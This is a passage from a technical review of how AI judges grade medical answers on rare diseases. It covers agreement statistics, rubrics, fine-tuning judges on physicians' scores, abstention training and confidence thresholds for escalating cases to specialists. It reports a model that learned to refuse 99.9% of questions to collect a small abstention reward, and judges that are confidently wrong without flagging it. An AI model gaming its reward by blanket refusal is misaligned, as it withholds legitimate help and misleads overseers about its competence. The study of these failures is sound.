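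Chu and colleagues compared an AI judge with clinical experts on the coherence of reports. Five experts each reviewed six cases, and the judge, scoring the same reports, agreed with them in 24 of the 30 comparisons. Scores counted as agreeing if they were within two points on a ten-point scale. This margin is generous, since a judge that gave every report an 8 would agree with any expert who gave 6 or more. But the weighted kappa was 0.76, which such a judge could not have achieved.

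The bigger problem is that the 30 assessments covered only ten cases, each reviewed by three experts. A judge that misreads a report may well disagree with all three experts, so the 30 results are not independent. In the worst case, the evidence is no better than 8 out of 10, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust their figures for the repeated cases.

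### High agreement when failures are rare

Even a precise agreement figure can mislead if nearly all the answers are acceptable. Suppose specialists approve 95 of 100 answers. A judge that approves everything agrees with them 95% of the time but catches none of the five bad answers. A second judge that rejects all five, along with five good ones, also agrees 95% of the time but is far more useful.

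Cohen's kappa separates the two judges by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the judge and the specialists each approved the same proportion of answers as before, but at random. The first judge approves everything, so its chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The second judge approves 90 answers, so its chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. Its kappa is 0.09 / 0.14, or about 0.64.

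Li and colleagues found a milder version of this gap in their review of AI judges in healthcare. In one study, a judge had a raw agreement of 0.80 with experts but a kappa of 0.59. Across the 13 studies they compared on raw agreement, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. The lowest figure came from classifying fine distinctions between biomedical terms, and the highest from scoring multiple-choice questions based on guidelines. Across the ten studies they compared on kappa, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. These results are respectable, but the review compares them by study and task and does not separate rare diseases from common ones.

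Kappa cannot measure agreement when no rater finds a failure. Chu and colleagues also asked whether the reports contained any hallucinations, meaning invented facts, and the AI judge and the experts answered no in all 30 assessments. Chance agreement is then 1, so kappa becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The judge raised no false alarms on these cases, but this gives no evidence that it would catch a hallucination, because the experts found none. Ten cases are also too few to show that hallucinations are rare. If a quarter of the system's reports contained one, a sample of ten would still contain none about 6% of the time.

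Developers should therefore also report the share of bad answers that the judge catches, which other measures can easily obscure. Chen and colleagues tested an automatic check for false statements on 100 summaries of health questions, ten of which contained one. The check was 93% accurate and raised no false alarms. Its seven errors must therefore all have been false statements that it missed, so it caught only three of the ten.

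The paper reports the check's sensitivity as 65%, which is the average of the 30% of bad summaries it caught and the 100% of good summaries it correctly passed. Sensitivity normally means only the share of bad cases caught, which would be 30%. By the paper's method, a check that never flagged anything would have a sensitivity of 50%, and its accuracy would be 90%.

A sample of 100 rare cases may contain only a handful of bad answers, so bad answers need heavier sampling too. The developer can add deliberate mistakes, such as the common misdiagnosis of each disease, but should report the share caught separately, because the judge may catch planted mistakes more or less often than natural ones.

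### When specialists disagree

The choice of reference standard can change a judge's result more than the choice of judge. In a study by Chen and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite as a warning, agreement fell from 83% with any one expert to 51% with the majority.

Matching any one expert was a very lenient standard. The four experts chose from three possible verdicts and all agreed on just 19% of the pairs. On the rest, they gave at least two different verdicts, so a judge choosing at random would match an expert at least two-thirds of the time. Random guessing would therefore have scored about 60% or more on this standard, compared with 33% against the majority verdict.

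For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues removed one expert at a time, took the majority verdict of the other three as the reference, and measured how often the removed expert and GPT-4 each matched it. The experts averaged 45% and GPT-4 averaged 47%, so GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with one another. But the experts agreed only weakly, with an average kappa between pairs of 0.04 to 0.24 on the five sets of text, partly because many of the summaries were similar in quality and the choice was a matter of taste.

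Disagreement about a rare disease may have a more specific cause, so the developer should ask the specialists for their reasons. If they lack a test result, the developer can look for it or mark the case as undecidable. If they read the rubric differently, the developer should rewrite it. If two treatments are both defensible, the reference standard should include both. If one specialist has treated the disease and the others have only read about it, a majority vote could easily produce the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues sensibly let their experts skip cases outside their field.

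When the reasons do not settle a disagreement, another specialist can decide. The two physicians in the study by Nguyen and colleagues disagreed on 66 of 240 answers, but their weighted kappa was 0.91, so most of the differences must have been small. A third physician, who also did not know which system had written each answer, could choose either score or give a new one. Nguyen and colleagues planned in advance to repeat the analysis with four ways of resolving disagreements. This is good practice because it shows whether a conclusion depends on the method chosen.

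Specialists will still disagree about some cases, and the developer should keep these in the test as a separate group. Removing them would inflate the judge's score on the kind of case that worries people. Scoring them against a single verdict would penalise the judge for agreeing with a competent minority. A more useful test checks whether the judge agrees with specialists when they are unanimous and becomes less confident when they are divided.

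## Improving the judge before escalating

If a judge does badly on rare cases, a developer can send those cases to specialists, but specialists are scarce, so it is worth trying to improve the judge first. Medical researchers have tried to improve doctors' diagnoses mainly either by warning them about bias in general or by giving them knowledge about the diseases in question or helping them recall it.

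### Teaching doctors to watch for bias

A cognitive forcing strategy is a deliberate check against a known bias, such as looking for a second diagnosis after finding the first. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) tested a 90-minute seminar on these strategies. Of 191 final-year medical students, 145 attended the seminar and 46 had the time for private study instead. More than three weeks later, all of them took an exam that included two cases that looked like a common condition but were an uncommon one, such as a lung abscess that looked like pneumonia. In both groups, 45% found the uncommon diagnosis.

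The exam also included cases with only one diagnosis to find. In these, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sherbino and colleagues did not randomise the students. The first eight groups on the rotation got the seminar and the next three did not. The study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 20 percentage points, so the seminar may have had a smaller benefit. An earlier pilot with 56 students also suggested that students applied and remembered the strategies poorly (Sherbino, Yip and colleagues, 2011, *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error*).

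A reminder during the case does not seem to work much better. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned doctors and students to solve ten online cases with or without a checklist called SLOW. Its questions were whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Those with the checklist got 2.8 cases right on average, compared with 3.1 for those without it. About three quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, which weakens the result. In separate interviews, doctors liked the checklist and felt it made them more thoughtful, so users' approval is a poor guide to whether such a tool works.

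Some trials have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals made fewer errors on written cases about bipolar disorder in children after learning about biases and how to counter them. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) cites a non-randomised study by Chew and colleagues in which students taught about biases also did better. Both studies used cases built around particular biases, and Jenkins's trial covered only one disorder. Training may help more when it is that specific.

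### Lists of diagnoses and deliberate reflection

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, compared a general instruction with specific help. They asked 90 medical students to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath, and randomly assigned how the students would do it. Some only gave a final diagnosis. Others had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered, and some of these also received a list of 17 possible causes. The right answer was on the list for half of the cases, and the students knew it might not be there.

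| Help the students received | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 |
| Instruction to list and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 |
| Instruction plus a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |
| Instruction plus a list without it | 43% | 68 |

Only the list with the right diagnosis clearly improved accuracy. The drop from 49% to 43% could be chance, but students with the incomplete list were significantly more confident than those with no help. A rare disease is more likely to be missing from the list than on it, because a list short enough to use will leave out most rare diseases.

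Shimizu and colleagues found the same contrast in a 2013 trial, which is listed in *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table from the American health agency AHRQ. Medical students made fewer errors with a list of possible diagnoses but not with a general checklist about bias, though the differences were small and inconsistent. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022) combined 26 studies in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* and estimated that reasoning tools bring small improvements overall.

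Deliberate reflection means going back over a case to look for evidence against the first diagnosis and compare it with alternatives. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019), 61 Brazilian students diagnosed 12 pictures of skin conditions. One group then reflected on each picture for three and a half minutes while the other did a crossword. The reflecting group went from 46.0% correct to 49.7%, and the other group went from 40.5% to 38.4%, so reflection widened the gap by only about six points.

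On the six harder pictures, the reflecting group got 22.7% right and the control group 16.7%, but the difference was not significant. The reflecting students' average confidence on those pictures was 59%. Reflection did not make them noticeably more aware of what they did not know.

*From Classroom to Clinic* (2025) describes the trial closest to a judge's task, in which 79 residents assessed patients who came with another doctor's diagnosis. Reflection reduced the share of misleading diagnoses they accepted from 25.9% to 17.6%, and raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0% when the referring doctor was right. Reflection may therefore help a judge assess someone else's answer, if the judge knows enough to think of a better one.

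Reflection has limits even for experts. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, doctors improved after analysing their first ideas about kidney cases, but about a third of their final diagnoses were still wrong, even though each case contained enough information to solve it. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes an experiment with dengue fever cases in which reflection did not always correct availability bias.

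In the two-hour exercise that protected Brazilian residents against availability bias, the residents compared their own notes with experts' notes, so they gained new knowledge as well as reflecting. Mamede and colleagues also counted how often residents gave a lookalike case the diagnosis from the earlier case. Across three lookalikes, residents did this an average of 0.30 times after the exercise and 0.60 times without it.

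These trials broadly support the view that general warnings do little and relevant knowledge does more. The comparison slightly favors knowledge, though, because a list containing the answer turns a difficult problem into a choice among 17 options. Nearly all participants were students or residents, and few of the diseases were rare.

### Warnings and instructions in the prompt

For an AI grader, the equivalent of the seminar is a sentence in the prompt warning that the disease may be rare and that mistakes can do serious harm. Adding it costs almost nothing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested similar warnings on 11 leading models answering questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The models could decline to answer, and the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which was up to 100 times the reward for a right one. At the highest penalty, a model that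 is right 90% of the time would lose an average of 9.1 points per question if it always answered, so it should answer only when almost certain. Yet the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat better results from a carefully written prompt. The prompt made models more willing to abstain on unanswerable questions, though the researchers doubted that it improved the models' reasoning about uncertainty. They also found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. The models in both studies are now old, and current ones may respond better to warnings.

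A warning cannot supply the name of a rare disease the grader hasn't learned. It could also make the grader flag rare diseases too often, so a developer should check that a new warning does not increase false alarms on common cases.

Asking the grader to consider alternatives is more promising. Before seeing the proposed answer, the grader reads the case, lists the diagnoses that could explain it and notes the findings for and against each. This requires one longer response per case. The trial of referral diagnoses gives this approach some support, although the residents in that trial saw the other doctor's diagnosis first. But Nguyen and colleagues found that a better prompt did not help with obscure diseases when the model had no sources. The list may also make a wrong verdict look thorough if the right disease is missing from it.

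### Rubrics written for the case

A specialist can put the missing knowledge into a rubric. For the patient with nosebleeds, the rubric could award points for connecting the red spots on the lips with the father's nosebleeds, and deduct points for settling on fragile capillaries without explaining either. A specialist has to spend time writing a rubric for every case, which is practical for a fixed test of a few hundred cases but not for a stream of new questions.

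Rubrics alone don't ensure that AI graders agree with doctors. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, September 2026) introduced GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to clinical answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models in seven studies. The researchers gave AI graders the same rubrics and measured how often their scores came close to the physicians'. A score counted as close if it was within one point on a five-point scale for the first and last tasks below, or within 10% of the maximum for the others.

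| Task | Physicians with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult journal cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% |
| Decisions about treatment and tests | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| Diagnosing real emergency patients | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% |

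No grader matched the physicians on all five tasks, and the graders disagreed with one another. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini gave an average of 74% of the maximum score, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A fixed correction for each grader would not solve this, because Claude's scores were much lower than the physicians' on the journal cases (71% against 88%) but higher on the emergency patients (82% against 78%). The three graders showed no systematic preference for their own answers on the four tasks where Buckley and colleagues could check.

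A well-presented answer can also score highly on a rubric when its diagnosis is wrong. In another experiment, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first few words of a case and scored its answer with PrecepTron, a grader they had trained. One opening described a 65-year-old man who had lost weight and stamina since his wife died. GPT-5's leading suggestions were depression, a hidden cancer such as bowel cancer, and heart failure. The man had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The answer still earned at least 80% of the points because the rubric gave credit for reasoning as well as for the diagnosis. For rare diseases, a rubric should probably cap the score of any answer that misses a dangerous diagnosis, however good its reasoning.

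### Reference answers

A reference answer is shorter than a rubric and easier to apply, since the grader only has to decide whether two answers agree. The hard part is establishing the right answer, which may take a genetic test or a panel of specialists. In the Johannesburg hospital study, the AI graders were given the specialists' diagnoses, and their scores matched the specialists' scores fairly well.

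Even so, PrecepTron made a mistake on a case with a known diagnosis. GPT-5 suggested three explanations for a 70-year-old woman's racing heart, all involving abnormal heart rhythms. She actually had a passage between her gullet and the sac around her heart, a rare complication of treatment for atrial fibrillation. PrecepTron gave GPT-5's list the top score, which is meant for lists that contain the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment and suggest that PrecepTron had learned the physicians' leniency. It looks more like a plain error, perhaps because GPT-5's list and the correct diagnosis both mention atrial fibrillation.

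The grader fails more seriously when the reference is wrong or leaves out a correct alternative. Suppose two treatments are defensible for a disease with forty known patients, and the reference names only the one its author uses. The grader will then confidently reject the other, much as the students with an incomplete list became more confident but no more accurate. In the Johannesburg study, senior doctors often sided with the AI systems over the original specialists in the most disputed cases. A grader using the specialists' diagnoses as its reference would have marked the AI answers that the senior doctors preferred as wrong.

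A developer can reduce this risk by asking the specialist to list every acceptable answer and to say what would make an unlisted answer acceptable. The grader also needs a way to report that an answer differs from the reference but may be right, so that someone can check it.

### Retrieved literature and citation checks

Most new cases have no rubric or reference answer, so the grader has to look up the relevant facts itself. The developer must maintain a collection of medical literature and pay for a search on each case, but this costs much less than paying a specialist. Searching can help a lot, as it did on OGCaReBench, though there the collection always contained the right report and the models were answering questions rather than grading.

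A search based on the proposed answer can end up just confirming it. If the grader looks up "fragile capillaries", it will find articles explaining that they cause nosebleeds. The grader should also search for the patient's most unusual features without naming any diagnosis. Even a good search may return nothing useful for a disease described in only two or three articles, so the grader should not treat a failed search as evidence against the disease.

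An automatic citation check, like the audit in the study of neuromuscular diseases, takes very few resources and can change graders' scores substantially. But it tests the sourcing, not the diagnosis. An answer that wrongly gives fragile capillaries as the cause can still cite real, relevant papers. A correct answer about a newly discovered disease may have almost nothing to cite. The check's result should therefore count towards a separate score for sourcing.

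### Training on physicians' scores

The developer can also train the judge on experts' scores. Buckley and colleagues made PrecepTron from Qwen3-32B, an open model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained a separate set for each rubric, on 2 to 46 cases per task. PrecepTron runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so a hospital can use it without sending patient data elsewhere.

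Training improved the judge's agreement with physicians on all five tasks. Agreement rose from 82% to 92% on the journal cases, from 76% to 81% on consultation notes and from 87% to 91% on emergency patients. On these three tasks, the judge agreed with physicians at least as often as they agreed with one another. On the 19-point rubric, agreement rose from 46% to 61% after training on just 93 scored answers to two cases. On treatment decisions, it rose from 72% to 80%, still far below the 95% agreement among physicians.

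The results look weaker when measured by kappa, which fell from 0.68 to 0.60 for emergency patients even though simple agreement improved. On the 19-point rubric, PrecepTron's kappa was 0.80 and the physicians' was 0.92. The rubric test also covered only four cases, with many answers to each, so it provides little evidence about how PrecepTron would do on new cases.

Buckley and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen3-32B's prompt using the same scored cases. Adding five scored examples helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. They recommend training the model rather than changing its prompt when agreement is too low. But they tested these prompts only on Qwen3-32B, and a stronger model might make better use of the examples.

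Most of the physicians' scores were high, so a judge could do well by predicting the usual score. The researchers therefore grouped the training answers by low, middle and high scores and repeated those in the smaller groups, up to five times each. Without this balancing, kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, while simple agreement fell only from 79% to 77%. On the other four tasks, kappa hardly changed, and on three of them simple agreement was slightly better without balancing.

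A developer could repeat rare cases in training in the same way, so that they count for more than ten comparisons in a thousand. The benefit would be limited, because repeating eight exceptions does not teach the judge about a ninth disease. Buckley and colleagues did not test rare diseases as a group, and they warn that small training sets may cover a rubric's unusual situations poorly.

PrecepTron learns the preferences and mistakes of the physicians who scored its training answers. Buckley and colleagues suggest that researchers could replace a generalist panel's preferences with specialists' by training it on specialists' scores, although they did not try this. For a new task, they advise starting with 50 to 100 answers scored by at least two physicians. These should include plenty of bad answers, since a judge trained only on a strong model's answers will learn little about recognising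 bad ones.

### Teaching a judge to abstain

Some cases will remain beyond the judge's knowledge, and it would be useful if it could recognise them. Ordinary training discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, a guess can only help. Mohamadi and colleagues instead gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than zero only if

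p > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 makes it worthwhile above 90%.

They first trained a small model on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 1, its errors fell from about 15% to below 2%, and it abstained on roughly 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. On hard math problems, a penalty of 10 reduced a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems.

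Rewarding a model for abstaining can teach it to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining to answer. The model ended up refusing 99.9% of the questions and getting none right. Under this scoring, refusing has a higher expected score than trying whenever the chance of success is below 5%, and it takes much less work than a search.

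Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain that a model may not recover once it refuses almost every time, because it makes too few attempts for training to reinforce the successful ones. They saw the same collapse in a maze with an easy exit, where a reward of 0.3 or more for taking the exit made the model stop trying to reach the goal. With a reward of 0.1, the model hardly ever took the exit.

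Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse by first training the model on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger one. The model then refused only 44% of questions, even with a reward of 0.8 for abstaining. It still lost many correct answers under a fixed reward, so the researchers set a different reward for each question. They set it higher for questions that an earlier version of the model had usually failed, and lowered it if the model began refusing too often overall. With the best setting, the model refused 19% of questions. The share of its answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

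Arora and colleagues changed the training objective instead, to

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error)

Here c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be, and abstaining counts as "no error". The logarithm of a number near zero is a very large negative number, so a model that never succeeds scores very badly no matter how safely it behaves. On problems from a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

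All of these models were answering questions, but a developer could reward a judge's verdicts in the same way. A penalty for errors would also make rare cases matter more. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, a judge that always preferred the standard answer was right on 970 of the 990 common cases and 2 of the 10 specialist ones. With a penalty of 9 points per error, it would earn 790 points on the common cases and lose 70 on the specialist ones, for a total of 720. Abstaining on the specialist cases would raise its total to 790. To do that, it would only have to detect that those cases were unusual, without identifying the right answers.

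Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may produce more refusals on subjects that the training data covers poorly. A judge's refusals are acceptable if someone competent then takes the case, but not if the developer discards it. The method also depends on correct labels. If generalists had marked the standard answer as right in all ten specialist cases, the judge would earn ten points for its confidence, and training would not reward it for abstaining.

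## Deciding which cases to escalate

A judge that has learned to abstain still needs a rule for when to abstain, usually a confidence threshold. Good statistical methods exist for choosing a threshold that keeps the overall error rate low. But rare cases are too few to influence that threshold much, and a judge can be confident about them for bad reasons.

### Choosing a threshold with *Trust or Escalate*

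Much recent work builds on the method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024). Its AI judges read two answers and predict which one people would prefer. The developer picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method searches for the lowest confidence threshold that meets it.

The first step is to measure confidence. When GPT-4 compared chatbot answers from a test called AlpacaEval, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues replaced stated confidence with "simulated annotators". The judge model is given five examples of one person's past choices and predicts what that person would choose in the new case. It does this for five people, and its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer, so confidence falls when the five predictions disagree.

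This reduced the gap to about 10 points. Examples with random labels reduced it to about 11, so imitating real people was only part of the reason. Varying the prompt may be enough to reveal which verdicts are unstable.

The second step uses a calibration set, here 500 cases that people have already judged. The developer starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it gradually. At each step, they count the cases that clear the threshold (n) and the judge's errors among them (k). The observed error rate, k/n, can look good by luck, so the method calculates an upper bound on the true rate:

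upper bound = the largest error rate at which P(k or fewer errors in n cases) ≥ δ

Here δ is how much risk of a false assurance the developer will accept, usually 10%. Suppose 200 calibration cases clear a threshold and the judge gets 12 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 8.8%, so this threshold meets a 10% limit on the error rate. At the next threshold, 260 cases clear and the judge gets 21 wrong. The observed rate is 8.1%, but the upper bound is about 10.7%, so the developer stops and keeps the previous threshold.

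The third step is optional and saves money. The developer arranges several judges in a cascade, from the cheapest to the strongest, and a case moves to the next judge only when the current one abstains. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The developer calibrates each judge's threshold on the cases that the earlier judges left undecided. With three judges, each gets a third of the 10% risk, so the thresholds are somewhat stricter than they would be with one judge.

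This guarantees, with 90% probability over the choice of calibration cases, that the judges will agree with people on at least 90% of the new cases they decide. The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases. It covers agreement with whoever labelled the calibration cases, even if they were crowd workers labelling questions about metabolic disease.

The method worked as promised in tests on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade decided 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 had to judge only 17.5% of the decided cases. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it gave its answer a probability above 85% met the target in 0.1% of splits. These models are now very old, but the method works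 with any judge.

The judges tended to abstain on cases where human annotators disagreed more. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority when the judges abstained, compared with 90% when they didn't. This is reassuring for matters of taste, but the worrying case in rare disease is one where every specialist would agree and the judge is confidently wrong.

### Newer versions of the method

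Most successors try to measure confidence better, so that the judge can decide more cases at the same error rate. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first then ends up near 50% and abstains. With an error limit of 10%, the method's error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, and it accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods did.

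*SCOPE* can accept more verdicts partly because its guarantee is weaker. At a 10% limit, each correct calibration verdict adds 0.1 points, each error subtracts 0.9, and a threshold passes once the total reaches 1. Ten correct verdicts with no errors are enough to pass, but under the bound that Jung and colleagues use, the true error rate could still be almost 21%. *SCOPE* keeps the error rate below 10% only on average across all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so a developer with one small set of rare cases could still get a higher rate.

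*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate confidence for the original cascade, and reports more reliable guarantees on all four of its test sets. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deals with judges that choose among many answers. As the number of answers grew from 5 to 20, higher confidence became a much poorer sign of agreement with people. The paper's judge therefore makes a shortlist and picks from it, or abstains if no answer stands out.

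The version closest to what a specialist judge needs adds a web search. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge first checks factual answers from memory. If its confidence is below a threshold, it searches the web and judges again, and it abstains if its confidence is still below a second threshold. On one set of trivia questions, with an error limit of 20%, a mid-sized judge settled about 45% of the answers without searching.

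This saves money, but it means that a confident judge never searches. Badshah and colleagues point out that judges may lack knowledge of rare entities and specialised fields, and that these failures are silent. If a judge were confident that a patient with HHT, an inherited blood-vessel disorder, had fragile capillaries, it would accept that diagnosis without looking anything up. Making the search compulsory would be safer for subjects where the developer knows the judge is weak.

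### How 90% overall can hide 50% on rare cases

Suppose, as in the earlier testing example, that 200 of a judge's 10,000 verdicts concern rare cases. If the judge agrees with experts on 90.8% of the common cases and 50% of the rare ones, its overall agreement is 90%. It would meet a 90% target even though its verdicts on rare cases are no better than chance.

A random calibration set will not reveal how often the judge gets rare cases wrong. A set of 500 cases would contain about 10 rare ones, and the judge would get about five of those wrong, along with 45 of the common ones. Even if it got every rare case right, the total would fall only from 50 errors to 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

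The problem gets worse if rare cases become more common after calibration, as they might when a general hospital's system moves to a specialist clinic. If rare cases made up 20% of the work, overall agreement would drop to about 83%. Jung and colleagues tested their method on answers from chatbots that were absent from the calibration set, and it held up well, but they didn't change how rare the subjects were.

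### Why a stricter threshold may not help

Raising the threshold, so that the judge decides only the cases it is surest about, can widen accuracy gaps between groups, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) show in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained image and text classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually pointed to the right answer. They then let the models abstain more and more often, and measured accuracy separately for each group.

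As the model abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy did not always benefit. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a misleading cue to hair colour, that group's accuracy fell. Results were mixed on three datasets, including one on detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, where the worst group was patients who had the fluid but no tube or other device to indicate it. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, widening the gap between them.

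Abstaining on low-confidence cases can lower a judge's accuracy on the rare cases it still decides. This happens when the judge is more confident on the cases it gets wrong more often. Suppose a judge is right on 50 of 100 rare cases. In 60 of them, a common diagnosis seems to fit, so the judge is confident, but it is right on only 24. In the other 40, an odd finding lowers its confidence, and it is right on 26. If it abstains on those 40, its accuracy on the rare cases it decides falls from 50% to 40%.

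Jones and colleagues proved that, when confidence scores have a fairly regular, symmetrical distribution, abstaining more helps a group if the model starts above 50% accuracy on it and hurts if the model starts below. A developer should therefore measure a judge's accuracy on rare cases before relying on any threshold for them. Jones and colleagues also found that models trained to be about equally accurate across groups improved in every group when they abstained, but this training requires group labels.

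These were classifiers, not language models acting as judges, and none of the groups was a set of rare diseases. But a common diagnosis that resembles a rare one is the sort of misleading cue that caused the problem. A confidence threshold would have a similar problem with clinicians, because their confidence hardly falls on hard cases.

### Certifying rare cases separately

The direct solution is to calibrate the judge on rare cases alone. The same upper bound gives the number of cases this takes. To certify 90% agreement with 90% confidence, a developer needs the following number of rare cases that clear the threshold:

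| Errors among them | Certifying one group | Certifying five groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 38 |
| 1 | 38 | 56 |
| 2 | 52 | 73 |

The first number comes from 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. A judge that is right only 90% of the time would get 22 cases in a row right less than 10% of the time, so a perfect run is good evidence that the judge is right more than 90% of the time. The numbers in the last column are higher because testing five groups creates five chances of a lucky result, so each group has to pass at 98% confidence.

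If 2% of cases are rare, a random calibration set would need about 1,100 cases to include 22 rare ones, and more if the judge abstains on some of them. The developer should select rare cases deliberately, as in testing. Even then, a good judge may fail, because one that is right on 95% of rare cases has only about a one-in-three chance of getting 22 in a row right.

As in testing, several verdicts on the same patient do not count as independent cases. Gurram (2026) measured the effect of this kind of overlap in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, using 13,859 pieces of information that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts. Errors tended to occur together on the same receipt, so the calibration set was worth only about half its apparent size. With an error limit of 10%, a guarantee that treated every item as independent allowed 17% of the items to be accepted,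 while one that treated each receipt as a single unit allowed only 6%.

### Guarantees within groups

Other researchers have found that a single threshold works less well for some groups than for others. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), one threshold met its overall target but was inaccurate within individual subject categories. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested small models on school science questions and changed the proportions of easy and hard ones. With a single threshold, the error rate then exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials.

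Salem and colleagues instead calculate a threshold for each group in a hierarchy, such as all questions, science questions and hard science questions. They also adjust for the number of groups, as in the last column of the table. For two of the three models, no group exceeded the limit in any of 500 trials. But the models answered far fewer questions. Qwen3-4B answered 48%, compared with 85% under a single threshold. Each group also contained about a third of the questions, so the test did not cover groups as small as 2%.

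This method's fallback rule would be dangerous for rare diseases. A group with fewer than 30 calibration cases gets no threshold of its own, so its cases use the threshold of the larger group that contains them. A case of a disease with forty known patients would probably get the threshold for medicine in general, which separate thresholds are meant to prevent. The developer should escalate cases by default when it cannot certify their group. In the example with 10,000 verdicts, that would send 200 cases, or 2%, to experts.

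Separate thresholds also require someone to know which group a case belongs to, and nobody would put a patient with undiagnosed HHT in the rare group. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a technique that could help, because it uses groups only during calibration. The judge scores how badly each of two labels, "rare disease" and "no rare disease", fits a case. The developer then takes known rare cases and finds the cut-off that about 90% of their "rare disease" scores fall below. A new case goes to an expert whenever its "rare disease" score is below that cut-off, even if the judge rates a common disease as more likely.

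On average, at least 90% of rare cases would then reach an expert, if future rare cases resemble those in the calibration set. The technique can work with as few as nine known rare cases. But with so few, whichever of them looked least like a rare disease sets the cut-off, so a great many common cases could fall below it too, and the guarantee doesn't limit these false alarms.

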